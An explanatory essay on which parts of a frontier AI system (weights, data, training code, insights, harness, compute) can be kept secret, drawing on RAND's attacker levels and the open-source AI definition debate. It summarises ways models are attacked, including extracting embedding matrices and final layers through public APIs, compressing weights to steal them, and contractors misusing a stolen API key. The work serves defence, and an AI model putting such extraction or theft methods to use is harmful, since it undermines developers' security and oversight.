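# Which parts of a frontier AI system can be kept secret, and what a leak of each lets others build

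## What a frontier AI system is made of

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. The best-known examples are the systems behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text, and often images, and produces text or computer code in reply. Training such a model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the companies keep much of the result secret. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, divided what a thief might want into the trained model and the three inputs used to make it: algorithms, data and hardware.

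That division is a good start, but each heading covers things that leak in very different ways. "Data" includes both web pages that anyone can collect and marking schemes that specialists wrote for a single customer. "Algorithms" range from a trick that fits in one sentence to tens of thousands of lines of code. The parts are easier to tell apart when listed in the order developers make them.

### From raw data to a product

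Developers begin by gathering trillions of words from the web and other sources. They remove duplicates and junk, decide how much of each kind of text to keep, and split it all into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (a token of English averages about four characters). Some of the text is synthetic, meaning that other AI models generated it. The American start-up Arcee AI trained its Trinity Large model on 17 trillion tokens, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), and The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* reports that over 8 trillion of them were synthetic. This work produces a dataset, the code that cleaned it, and a recipe, which lists the sources, filters and proportions. The recipe is much smaller than the dataset, and a competitor that can collect its own web pages might well prefer the recipe.

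Researchers also choose the architecture, the design that determines how the model uses its weights to turn an input into an output. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers the model learns in training, and engineers measure a model's size by counting them. The architecture and the weights together make up the model.

The weights start out random. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model predicts the next token of a passage, and the training code adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more probable. Trillions of such predictions produce a base model, which can continue almost any text but follows instructions poorly. Pretraining uses the dataset, the training code and a great deal of compute (chips, power and time). It produces more than the final weights. *OLMo* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes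 nearly everything it makes, lists more than 500 checkpoints (copies of the weights saved every 1,000 steps), all the measurements logged during training, and tools for finding out which text the model had seen at which step.

A small part of the training data can account for much of a model's performance. The institute's later report *Olmo 3* (2025) gives scores for a 7-billion-parameter model at several points in training. After 5.9 trillion tokens, the model scored 23.5 on mathematics. The team then switched to a selected mixture richer in scientific and technical material, and after another 0.1 trillion tokens, under 2% of the total, the model scored 59.8. Its score on multiple-choice science questions rose much less, from 64.0 to 67.2, so the gain depends heavily on what the selected data resembles.

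Post-training is the later stages of training, which make a pretrained model useful. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts practice tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training code makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. These stages use expert data, which is the examples, ratings and marking schemes that paid experts write. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an elaborate version. The company trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, each on selected examples and then by reinforcement learning. It then trained one general model to match the specialists. After a process like this, the developer has the released weights, a set of specialist models that no customer sees, and the graders and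 practice tasks used to train them.

Mistral's Large 4 model is an example of how much post-training can add. The French company previewed the model in October 2026, then trained it for three more weeks using reinforcement learning guided by customers' comments. This raised its score on a test of coding work from 28% to 41%, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). The figures are Mistral's own. If they are accurate, anyone who had copied the weights at the preview would have had a noticeably worse model than the one Mistral published that month.

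To turn the model into a product, engineers add a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. They also write the code that runs the model cheaply for many users at once. Most customers use the model through an API, a paid connection that lets them send requests without receiving the weights.

Developing a frontier model also produces a record of what failed. In Arcee's early training runs, some parts of the network stopped receiving tokens and the model stopped improving. The Decoder reports that the team traced the fault to a balancing method that applied the same size of correction to small and large imbalances. The team wrote a replacement and, because it was short of time, added five other stabilising measures at the same time. The final run went smoothly. The finished weights contain no record of these problems or fixes, and because Arcee made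 all six changes together, it may find it hard to tell which of them mattered.

Failed and preparatory work can also cost far more than the run that succeeds. DeepSeek reported $5.6 million of training compute for an earlier model, V3, and said the figure excluded prior research and experiments. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), compares this with an outside estimate that the company's total spending on hardware was well over $500 million. That hardware served other projects too, so the two numbers do not measure the same thing, but the gap gives some idea of what a quoted training cost can omit.

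The other product is the staff's know-how, such as a sense of which warning signs matter in a training run, and some of it is never written down. Know-how or a technique counts as an algorithmic insight if it makes models better, or cheaper to train or run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find such insights at every stage, from the choice of architecture to the harness. A convenient measure of an insight's value is its compute multiplier, the factor by which a better method or dataset cuts the compute needed for the same result. A multiplier of two halves the compute.

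Developers who publish a model seldom publish all of this. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, but usually not the training data or the full training code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe. Some models are fully open, which means they come with weights, training data, code and training records. The Allen Institute's *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) gives a long list of such material, and the chip maker AMD's *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces the release of the weights, training configurations, data mixtures and code for a model of 16 billion parameters. Neither release could include the developers' judgement or the chips they used.

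### Copies and chips

Weights, datasets, code and written methods are information, so someone can copy them while the owner keeps the originals and goes on using them. The owner loses exclusive access, possibly without noticing, and cannot regain it once copies have spread.

A chip is what economists call a rival good, because only one party can use it at a time and a thief who takes it deprives the owner of it. A chip's design is non-rival, like a recipe or a melody, because it is information that many people can use at once. A thief can copy the design, but Toner points out that the copy has limited use without access to the most advanced factories, nearly all of which belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC.

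Staff fall in between, because a researcher who moves to a competitor brings ideas that former colleagues still have, but now works only for the new employer.

The value of a copied component depends on what its new holder already has. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that a frontier model's weights give a thief a capability that is ready to use without further research. A stolen training method can't be run, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards if the thief also has enough compute, data and engineering talent. A partial leak is the loss of one component, or part of one, without the others needed to rebuild the system. Such leaks are hard to judge mostly because their effect depends on whether the thief has these other resources.

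### Four ways to lose an advantage

The most direct way for a developer to lose the lead a secret gives is for an intruder or an employee to copy it. They can copy anything from a file of weights to a paragraph in an internal message, and the copy is as good as the original.

A competitor can also approximate a part from the system's outputs. Anyone with API access can collect a model's answers and train another model on them, which is called distillation. The new model imitates some of the original's behaviour. Toner stresses that distillation cannot copy a whole model, because it only replaces or shortens certain steps, mainly making training data, and the imitator must still build the rest.

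A competitor can also infer an idea from outside, using visible signs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that published test results, a model's outputs and its response speed can reveal some of its architecture. Some ideas are obvious to every user, such as training a model to reason at length before it answers, while others, such as a subtle change to the training procedure, leave no trace that an outsider could find.

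Finally, others may discover the same thing independently, which ends the advantage without any leak. The RAND report treats this as part of an insight's shelf life, which it suggests may be weeks for some innovations and years for others.

Developers often combine what they learn from competitors with their own research. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* recounts that DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length, four months after OpenAI announced o1, its first model of that kind. OpenAI had not published its method, but every competitor learned from the announcement that such a method existed and was worth looking for. It is hard to tell from the dates alone how much of R1 came from that hint and how much from DeepSeek's own research. The distinction matters in practice because locks, access controls and staff vetting, which RAND's researchers grade into security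 levels, can prevent copying but not independent discovery.

### Two rules of thumb and a model to try them on

Estimating the value of a leak requires a rough idea of how much it costs to train and run a model. Both costs depend on how many of the model's weights are active.

Older designs use every weight to process every token. Most of the largest open-weight models now use a mixture of experts, an architecture that divides much of the network into separate blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Trinity Large has 256 experts and uses four per token, so about 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters are active at each step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the effect using Mixtral, an earlier model that activates 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters. The amount of calculation depends on the active parameters, but memory must hold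 all of them because the next token may need any expert. Trinity Large therefore needs roughly as much calculation per token as Mixtral but more than eight times the memory.

The unit of calculation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Two approximations cover most purposes:

- Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens
- Running compute ≈ 2 × active parameters, for each token

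The 2 comes from the two operations a network performs with each weight, multiplying it by an incoming number and adding the product to a running total. Training does the same and then works backwards through the network to find out how each weight should change, which takes about four more operations per weight, for a total of about six.

Regulators appear to count compute the same way. The European Commission (2025) included a method of estimating compute from the architecture in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces one of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, at 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. That figure is 6 times the product of the parameter and token counts. The rules underestimate compute for very long inputs because they leave out the work of relating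 tokens to one another, which *DeepSeek-V4* identifies as the main computational burden at extreme lengths.

We can compare different leaks on the same scale using a hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active per token, pretrained on 20 trillion tokens. Training it takes 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Running it takes 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so the training compute would be enough to process 60 trillion tokens. Someone who obtains the weights can skip the training and needs only 10¹¹ FLOP for each token they process.

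The size of the file depends on how precisely the developer stores each weight. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, the hypothetical model fills 2 terabytes, and at 8 bits it fills 1. DeepSeek goes lower, storing most of V4's expert weights at 4 bits, and Mistral planned 8-bit and 4-bit versions of Large 4, to run on four to eight chips, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*. The training text is much larger, at about 80 terabytes for 20 trillion tokens, assuming four characters per token.

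These proportions are typical of a large open-weight model in 2026. The closest match is Large 4, which has 1.05 trillion parameters, 52 billion of them active (Mistral, 2026). The largest, Moonshot's Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters in total, according to NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants*. Training on 20 trillion tokens is also common, and the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a plan to use the same number for a far smaller model. The table applies the training rule to three models with known figures.

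| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Pretraining tokens | Training FLOP by the rule | File at 8 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical model | 1 trillion | 50 billion | 20 trillion | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 1 TB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 TB |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.4 TB |
| Solar Open | 103 billion | 12 billion | 20 trillion (planned) | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 0.1 TB |

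OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models. Toner thinks the weights of such a model probably fill several terabytes. That would mean it has somewhat more parameters than the hypothetical model, or about as many stored at higher precision. The FLOP column counts only one successful pretraining run and excludes post-training and failed runs.

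## How to tell which parts can be kept secret

How well a developer can protect one part of an AI system depends mostly on a few ordinary properties of that part. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list several in their RAND study of July 2026. They wrote the list for algorithmic insights, but it works equally well for weights, data and code. As questions, the main ones are:

- How large is it? Anyone can remember a sentence, but a thief who wants a terabyte has to move a file.
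- How many people need it for their work? Each of them could leak it, by accident or on purpose.
- Where does it live? It may be on a guarded server, on a laptop, in a chat message or in someone's memory, and often in several of these places at once.
- Can outsiders observe it? Internal security can't hide something that every customer sees.
- How long does it stay valuable? A secret that rivals will discover within weeks may not justify much inconvenience.

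The researchers find no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. Some valuable insights are compact and so hard to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. People at their workshop said an idea like this could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halved the compute needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a rival who lacks an insight with a compute multiplier of m needs roughly 8 × log₂(m) months of ordinary progress to make up for it, which is eight months for a multiplier of 2 and about 27 months for a multiplier of 10. The owner also keeps improving during that time, so the lead lasts until rivals find the same idea or a better one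 replaces it.

### The easiest part to guard and the hardest

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) gave two reasons for studying weights before anything else. A thief who has them can use the model without restrictions at little further cost, and the weights are easier to protect than the architecture or the training data.

Model weights are easier to protect mainly because they form one very large file that hardly anyone needs to read. Customers and most staff need only the model's answers, so the developer can keep the weights on a limited number of servers, behind software that returns answers but never the file itself. The developer can also watch for unusually large transfers. But Brown, Rivera and colleagues found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) that a thief could compress weights much further than developers normally do, which weakens the protection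 that file size gives.

Model weights are hard to keep secret, even if they are easier to protect than some other parts of the system. A commercial model has to be available online at all hours, so its weights can't be kept only in offline storage, and a thief needs just one badly guarded copy. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how few people should have access. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

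The architecture is much harder to hide. It is small enough for an engineer to remember, and many more people need to know it, including those looking for improvements and those making the model run faster.

Insights in general have the same problem, but worse. RAND recommends that, from its second security level up, developers store weights only on servers and never on laptops. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that any such rule could work for insights, because researchers use them all day in code, documents, messages and conversation. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, lists several security lapses at frontier companies, including one in 2023 in which a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about the company's technology.

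Staff can also give insights away without noticing. AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly and may not know which details their employer regards as secret. Former employees may not realise that something they learned in the job was proprietary. Knowing which approaches failed is also valuable, and a former employee can tell new colleagues about them without taking any files.

An AI coding assistant that can search a company's entire codebase may also leak confidential code by suggesting it to an employee who has no permission to open the original file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security staff at frontier companies are increasingly worried about this.

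Some insights are harder to steal because they are too long to memorise. A thief who wants the code of a complete training system, for example, has to copy files and might leave traces. The hardest secrets to keep are short ideas that many people need and that work on almost any model.

### What outsiders can see

Some information gets out without a leak because the developer is selling a product. Customers can see that a capability exists, and competitors can test it as thoroughly as they like.

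Price and speed are weaker clues. A cheap, fast model probably has fewer active parameters than an expensive, slow one, but its developer may instead have better chips, serve more customers at once or sell at a loss. An outsider can't easily tell which from the price alone.

In 2024, researchers recovered exact details of models through public APIs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention the extraction of embedding matrices from OpenAI models with ordinary customer access. An embedding matrix links each token to a list of numbers the model uses internally. Brown and colleagues cite related work by Carlini and others, who recovered a model's exact final layer, which turns its internal state into a score for every possible next token. The shape of that layer reveals the model's width, a basic architectural choice that sets how many numbers make up its internal state. OpenAI and Google later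 changed their APIs to make this kind of extraction harder.

The final layer is only a small part of a large model. If the hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters had a width of 8,000 and a vocabulary of 125,000 tokens, its final layer would hold 8,000 × 125,000 = 1 billion weights, or a thousandth of the total. A competitor who obtained only this layer would learn something about the design but could not run the model.

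### Matching the defence to the attacker

Whether a secret is safe also depends on who wants it. RAND defined five levels of attacker and a matching security level for each. Its descriptions of the attackers are unusually concrete:

| Level | Typical attacker | Rough scale of the operation | One of the measures for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login |
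| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights stored only on servers |
| 3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has fewer resources but more access | Interfaces that make copying the weights harder |
| 4 | Leading state-sponsored groups, in routine operations | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
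| 5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Storage on a completely isolated network, except for weights in use |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. Level 5 means only that the system could plausibly resist most attacks. In 2024, RAND considered that level "currently not possible" to reach and expected that companies would need help from national security agencies.

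To build the scheme, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists, and searched for real cases. They identified 38 attack vectors, or ways someone might get at the weights, and scored how feasible each was for each level of attacker. Eight were probably infeasible for attackers at levels 1 to 3 but feasible at level 4 or 5, so a company that prepares only for criminals could miss all eight.

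Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the scheme to insights. They held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 with twenty experts, ten of them remote, and interviewed eight experts individually. Their list has 44 vectors, 38 of them carried over from the earlier framework. The six new ones include former employees, conversations designed to draw out information, and looking over a researcher's shoulder, which may be enough to steal an idea but is of little use for stealing terabytes of weights.

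The experts rated attacks that exploit personnel and poor procedures as highly feasible for attackers at every level, including amateurs. Such attacks take advantage of exposed passwords, faulty settings, staff who can be tricked, and former employees who talk. They don't require much skill because they rely on the defender's mistakes. The experts were most worried about human intelligence, which means getting secrets through people.

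### One training recipe, six ways of sharing it

The 2026 study illustrates its levels with a story about an imaginary company, FrontierOrg. The company's training team has developed a recipe, a combination of techniques and settings, that greatly reduces the compute needed to train a model. Dr. Chen, who works on the data team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the training data because her team is deciding what data to prioritise next.

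If the recipe has no special protection, an employee who needs it asks a colleague, who pastes all of it into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read. The employee then downloads it to her laptop. An attacker who gets into her laptop, or into the account of anyone in the channel, has the recipe, and the company has no record of who saw it.

At level 1, FrontierOrg encrypts and logs its messages and requires a secure login. But every employee can open the training team's files, so an attacker who steals any employee's account can open them too.

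At Level 2, people start sharing sensitive work only with those who need it. Dr. Chen asks her manager, who asks the head of the training team, who sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data. The summary tells her all she needs to know, and an attacker who takes over her account no longer gets the recipe.

At level 3, the company formalizes this habit. It divides its secrets into codenamed compartments, and staff sign a separate confidentiality agreement for each. A researcher with the right clearance writes the summary, which goes through a monitored channel. The monitoring system raises an alert because these two compartments have never exchanged information.

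At level 4, two people must approve the request. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an attacker who controls every server on the data team still can't read the training team's files. Dr. Chen's copy of the summary carries a unique mark, so the company can trace a leak back to her.

At level 5, the two teams work in separate, shielded buildings, and Dr. Chen doesn't know who is on the other team. Her question goes through administrators who are not cleared to see technical material. Two researchers write the answer, a security officer checks it, and staff hand it over on a storage device with two people present. Nobody may work on the recipe from home, and the company might require some staff to live on site.

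Level 2 seems worthwhile, since it removes a large risk and requires a few extra messages. The later levels protect against stronger attackers but slow ordinary research, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that the strictest separation is particularly difficult for researchers who need to combine ideas from different fields. Even at level 5, the training team knows the recipe. Compartments reduce the number of people who can reveal it, but the company has to rely on vetting and travel restrictions for the people who know it.

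### What the expert ratings can tell us

Several national security specialists told RAND that most of the major state attacks they knew about had never become public. Counting published cases would therefore make states look less dangerous than they are, which is a good reason to ask experts instead. The experts also agreed on a good deal, including the basic measures at levels 1 and 2 and that insiders are a serious threat.

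But a score in the 2024 study describes how likely a single operation is to succeed at one step of an attack on an average technology company with level 1 security, not how likely theft is at a particular company. Repeated attempts also raise the odds. If ten independent attempts each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

The scores are also less precise than they look. Most experts in the 2024 study commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND describes each score as a conceptual centre of opinion, not a mathematical average. For the 2026 study, experts gave yes-or-no ratings, which the researchers combined and converted to a five-point scale. The resulting scores reflect how many experts considered an attack feasible more than how often it would work. The study refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but the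 appendix contains the story of Dr. Chen instead, so readers can't check how much the experts disagreed.

A different group of 20 experts might well have set the higher levels differently. The 2026 group included three specialists in human-source intelligence and only one in AI research. Some experts with a background in conventional cybersecurity questioned whether soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the cost, while most of those from intelligence work thought them essential against states. But I would be surprised if another group had decided that staff and conversations were a minor risk, because people can easily pass on a short idea.

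### What laboratories say about their own security

Deciding where a company stands on RAND's levels takes some interpretation, because they are not a certification scheme. Anthropic has its own scale, and adopted the third level, ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists protecting the weights from theft as one of the standard's purposes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that the company's 2026 policy keeps the ASL-3 measures and requires protection against insiders. He adds that its recommendations for the industry include RAND's level 4, though this is not a claim that Anthropic has reached that level.

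In August 2026, OpenAI announced stricter controls for its more capable models, including stronger encryption and protection of weights. It paused internal work on its upcoming model, Astra, that did not yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) then put the model in the company's Critical category for cybersecurity. OpenAI believes that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. Hackers could try to steal the weights of such a model and use them in further attacks.

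According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI's framework also includes encrypting weights in storage and in transit and requiring several people to approve certain actions. RAND's scheme lists encryption in transit at level 2 and approval by several people at level 3. These measures are consistent with level 3 but don't establish that OpenAI meets it, because each level requires many other measures.

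An outside estimate in *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly level 3. If that is right, they should be able to stop most criminal groups and insiders, but not a determined state.

A single level can hide large differences within a company. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key and were using its models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable, for unauthorised purposes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the access had stayed open for several weeks but that nobody took any weights. The contractors could use the model but not copy it. A company may also choose different levels for different secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that aims for level 4 for its weights and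 level 2 for its insights.

### The parts in between

Neither RAND study rates the security of raw datasets or compute, but answering the five questions still gives a fair idea of how secret each can be kept.

Pretraining data is bulky, at about 80 terabytes for the hypothetical model, and few people need a complete copy. But a rival can collect or buy much of the same text without stealing anything. The recipe may fit on a few pages and is about as hard to protect as any other insight.

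Expert data is smaller and more exclusive. A million examples of a thousand words each would take up about 6 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Developers often buy this data from outside vendors, whose staff and contractors see it as they write it. Keeping it secret then depends on the vendor's security as well as the developer's, as the breach at the data vendor Mercor showed. The data will probably stay valuable until models master the tasks in it or rivals commission something equivalent.

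Training code takes up very little space, and many engineers need it every day. Unlike a short idea, it is too long to memorise, so the company can at least monitor who downloads it. Code written for one company's chips and internal tools may need a lot of work before it runs anywhere else, though the ideas in it may be useful immediately.

The harness is difficult to hide because users see much of what it does, including which tools the model calls and in what order, and parts of it may run on the customer's computer. The leak of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, exposed details that users could not see, but competitors could already study the product's behaviour. Developers revise a harness often as their models improve, so a stolen copy probably loses value fairly quickly.

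Compute is harder to hide than an insight, but outsiders don't gain any by learning about it. They can see a large data centre from the road or from space. The developer may want to hide how many chips it has or what it is training, but it keeps its compute advantage even if everyone knows.

The table compares the seven parts. The last column is a judgement based on the other answers, not a measurement.

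| Part | Size | Who needs it | Where it lives | Visible from outside? | How long it stays valuable | How well it can be kept secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Terabytes, in one file | Very few need the file itself | Guarded servers | Only small details | Until better models are easy to get | Best of all the parts, though not against top state attackers |
| Pretraining data | Tens of terabytes; the recipe may be a few pages | Data and training teams | Company storage; much of the original text is public | Partly | Years, but rivals can collect their own | Full dataset fairly well, recipe poorly |
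| Expert data | Gigabytes | Data teams, vendors and contractors | Developer's and vendors' systems | Hardly | Until models master the tasks | Only as well as the weakest vendor protects it |
| Training code | Megabytes | Many engineers and researchers | Code repositories and work computers | Hardly | Months to years | Moderately |
| Insights | From one sentence to thousands of lines | Often entire research teams | Code, documents, messages and memories | Sometimes | Weeks to years | Worst, especially if short |
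| Harness | Megabytes | Product engineers, sometimes customers | Servers and customers' computers | Largely | Probably months | Poorly once customers have it |
| Compute | Buildings full of chips | Operators and training teams | Data centres | Yes, though not its exact use | As long as the chips remain competitive | Poorly, but nobody can copy it |

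## What full publication allows: open-source software and open models compared

Some developers publish everything that frontier companies try to protect. Their fully open models usually come with instructions too, which a thief would not normally get, so full publication is the extreme case of a leak. If a rival has all this material and still can't build an equally good system, something other than secrecy is stopping it.

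### Rebuilding a program and rebuilding a model

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read and edit. A compiler translates this into a binary, a file of instructions for the computer to run. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. Someone who dislikes how a program sorts its files can find the relevant line, change it and rebuild the program in minutes on an ordinary computer.

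A model's weights resemble a compiled program, because a computer can run them but nobody can read them. The closest thing to source code is the training data, training code and method that produced the weights. Training corresponds to compiling, but it can require thousands of chips for weeks.

A model's training is also hard to repeat exactly. The Open Source Initiative is a non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software. Its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* compares language models with the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Anyone can reliably rebuild the kernel's binary from its source code, but even a model's creators struggle to replicate its training.

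Published models are harder to check than published software. If two people compile the same source code with the same tools, they can get identical files, which confirms that the binary came from that source. Retraining doesn't offer such a clean test, even for small models. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compared language models with brain recordings, published its training text and settings. Each comparable model took 10 to 11 hours to train on one chip, but the results were not identical on different devices. Chips may add long lists of numbers in different orders and round them differently, and these small differences grow over many steps. Anyone who retrains a published model therefore has to compare test scores instead of files, and similar scores can't prove that the developer disclosed all the data.

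### Changing a model without its source

The analogy between weights and binaries works less well for modification. Programmers want the source code because editing a binary directly is slow and error-prone. Weights are much easier to modify, because anyone who has them can continue training the model on new examples without the original data.

Even the Allen Institute, which publishes its own models in full, works this way. In December 2026 it released DR Tulu 2, a model that searches the web and writes research reports. According to GIGAZINE's *わずか40億パラメーターで100倍規模の大型AIモデルに匹敵する調査能力を備えた「DR Tulu 2」が登場*, the institute made it by applying reinforcement learning to Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The article also says that DR Tulu 2 rivals models about 100 times its size at this kind of research. The institute didn't have to know what Alibaba used for pretraining.

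The original data matters more for other purposes. A developer who wants a version of a model that was not trained on certain books has to retrain it on the data without them. Researchers also need the data to find out whether a model was trained on the questions in a test. *Olmo 3* cites experiments on open-weight models in which meaningless rewards improved test scores as much as rewards for correct answers. One possible reason is that the test questions were in the models' earlier training data, but outsiders could not check because they did not have that data. The Olmo 3 team therefore released a version of the model for such experiments and removed overlaps between its reinforcement learning tasks and its earlier training data.

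### The dispute over the word "open"

Because weights are useful without their source, people disagree about how much a developer must publish before calling a model open source. In October 2024, the Open Source Initiative released its definition of open-source AI. A developer must provide the weights and the complete code for training and running the system, together with "data information". This means enough detail for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system". What the developer has to do with the data itself depends on its legal status:

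- **Open data**, which anyone may copy and pass on: share it.
- **Public data**, such as web pages: say where to find it.
- **Obtainable data**, which may cost money: say where to get it.
- **Unshareable data**, such as medical records: describe it closely enough that, for example, a hospital could build a matching dataset from its own patients.

In effect, the definition always requires a description of how the dataset was made, but not always the dataset itself. The description may be enough for web text, but it is a poor substitute for medical records or expert data.

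The initiative's main reason for this compromise is legal. European copyright exceptions let developers train on copyrighted text but not redistribute it, according to All Things Open, a site about open-source technology. Requiring all the data would restrict open-source AI to smaller datasets and exclude models trained on private records. The volunteers who helped draft the definition also thought that the code for training and data processing was more important than the data for modifying a system. When they tried the definition on existing models, OLMo, Pythia and three others passed. Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral were among those that failed because they lacked required parts, had unsuitable licences, or both.

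By December 2024 at least 20 organisations, including Mozilla, had endorsed the definition, according to Cassel (2024), in *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition*. But many long-standing advocates of free software rejected it. Kühn (2024), who works for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, objected in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* that it doesn't ensure the public can reproduce a system. By his account, the initiative saw no point in a definition that no existing system could meet. Kühn thought it should have published recommendations instead, because companies would soon rely on a formal definition and make it almost impossible to tighten. He admitted that he didn't know whether respecting users' rights requires all training data to be freely licensed, and expected a good answer to take at least a decade.

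Others have taken a firmer position on the data. The Free Software Foundation argues that training data should be free so that users can retrain a model from scratch, not only adjust it. A proposal by a developer of Debian, a Linux-based operating system, would have rejected some models that the initiative's definition may allow. On the initiative's own forum, a critic who wrote *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data* objected to comparing missing training data with a proprietary system library. A user can run an open-source text editor on a proprietary operating system and still verify what the editor does, but the training data shapes everything a model produces.

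The critics are right that "data information" is hard to verify. The surest way to check whether a description is sufficient is to retrain the model, and hardly anyone can afford to retrain a large one. But the legal problem is just as real, and a stricter definition would not make the data legal to share. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* (2024) takes the sensible middle position that the definition is mainly useful for identifying what is not open source.

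*The Model Openness Framework* (2024) grades models by how complete and how openly licensed their release is, instead of dividing them into open and closed. Its Open Model class covers the architecture, final weights and documentation. Open Tooling adds the code for training, running and testing the model, and Open Science adds the datasets and intermediate checkpoints. For judging a leak, a list of components like this is more useful than the word "open" because it shows what the recipient has and what is missing.

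None of these schemes provides the chips needed to train a model. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Open (for Business)* (2023) that AI depends on costly resources controlled by a few large technology companies. Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes their warning that people are projecting the promises of open-source software onto "open" AI. A volunteer can rebuild a free text editor at home. How far the same is true of a model depends on the cost of repeating its training run, and some fully open developers have published enough to calculate that cost.

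### What a rerun of Olmo 3 would cost

The Allen Institute released Olmo 3 in November 2025, in sizes of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Along with the weights, it published the mixture of about 6 trillion tokens it had prepared for pretraining and a pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens from which others can make their own mixture. It also released the post-training data, the code for every stage, the training logs and all intermediate checkpoints. Researchers with little compute can download samples of 150 billion and 10 billion tokens for small experiments.

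Training and evaluating the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 1.38 million chip-hours. The team estimates that this cost $2.75 million, at $2 per chip-hour. It then continued reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips to make Olmo 3.1. At the same price, this adds about $226,000, for a total of nearly $3 million.

Pretraining took most of the time. It ran for 9.5 days on half the cluster and 35 days on all of it, or about 977,000 chip-hours. At the team's reported normal speed, training on the same 5.5 trillion tokens would have taken about 780,000 chip-hours. The remaining fifth probably went to crashes, restarts and other engineering problems, which the team included in its count.

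Someone repeating the work could save a little money by skipping the search for good settings. For one post-training stage, the institute tried four learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the weights. Each trial used 256 chips for 36 hours. Someone who already knew the best rate would need only one trial, saving about 28,000 chip-hours, or $55,000.

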